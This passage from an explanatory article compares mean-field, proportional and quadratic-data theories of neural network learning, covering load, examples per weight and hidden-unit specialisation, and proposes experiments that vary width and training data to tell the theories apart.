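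Barbier and colleagues compare the number of examples with the number of weights rather than hidden units, and note that large language models typically have between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² parameters and a comparable number of training tokens. A model with width 10⁴ and 10¹¹ weights, trained on 10¹² tokens, would have a load of 10⁸, far outside any range in which the rescaling theory has been accurate, but only ten tokens per weight. Baglioni and colleagues concede that quadratic scaling could describe such pretraining better. Smaller tasks can fall between the limits. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, has a load of 60 and 0.08 examples per weight.

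The argument from language models is weakest where it infers a model's behaviour from its number of examples and weights. Tokens in a text are not independent Gaussian inputs, and a language model sees most of them only once or twice, whereas the Bayes-optimal theory describes unlimited computation on a fixed data set. In Barbier and colleagues' experiments, Adam often stopped at the unspecialised solution. A model could therefore have as many examples as weights and still not show the specialisation that distinguishes this limit.

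The three views make different predictions for what happens when the width doubles.

| View | What grows with the width | Examples needed to keep the network in the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field, infinite width | Nothing else | The same number |
| Proportional limit | P and d | Twice as many |
| Quadratic data | d, and P as its square | Four times as many |

An experiment could vary width and the amount of training data independently, under both output scalings, and see which combinations give the same learning curve. Existing series of language models increase width and data together, so they are little help here. Using synthetic inputs or images at several resolutions would also let the experiment vary the input dimension d. Baglioni and colleagues estimate that posterior sampling is feasible for N and P of about 10,000 at a load near one, which would test the proportional limit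 more strictly than widths of a few hundred.

Real data have no teacher whose neurons can be compared with the student's, so specialisation has to be measured differently. One way is to train two students on separate samples of the same data and match their hidden units. If both have specialised, individual units should correspond across the two networks. If they have learned only collective quantities such as the matrix WᵀW, their outputs can agree closely without any such correspondence.
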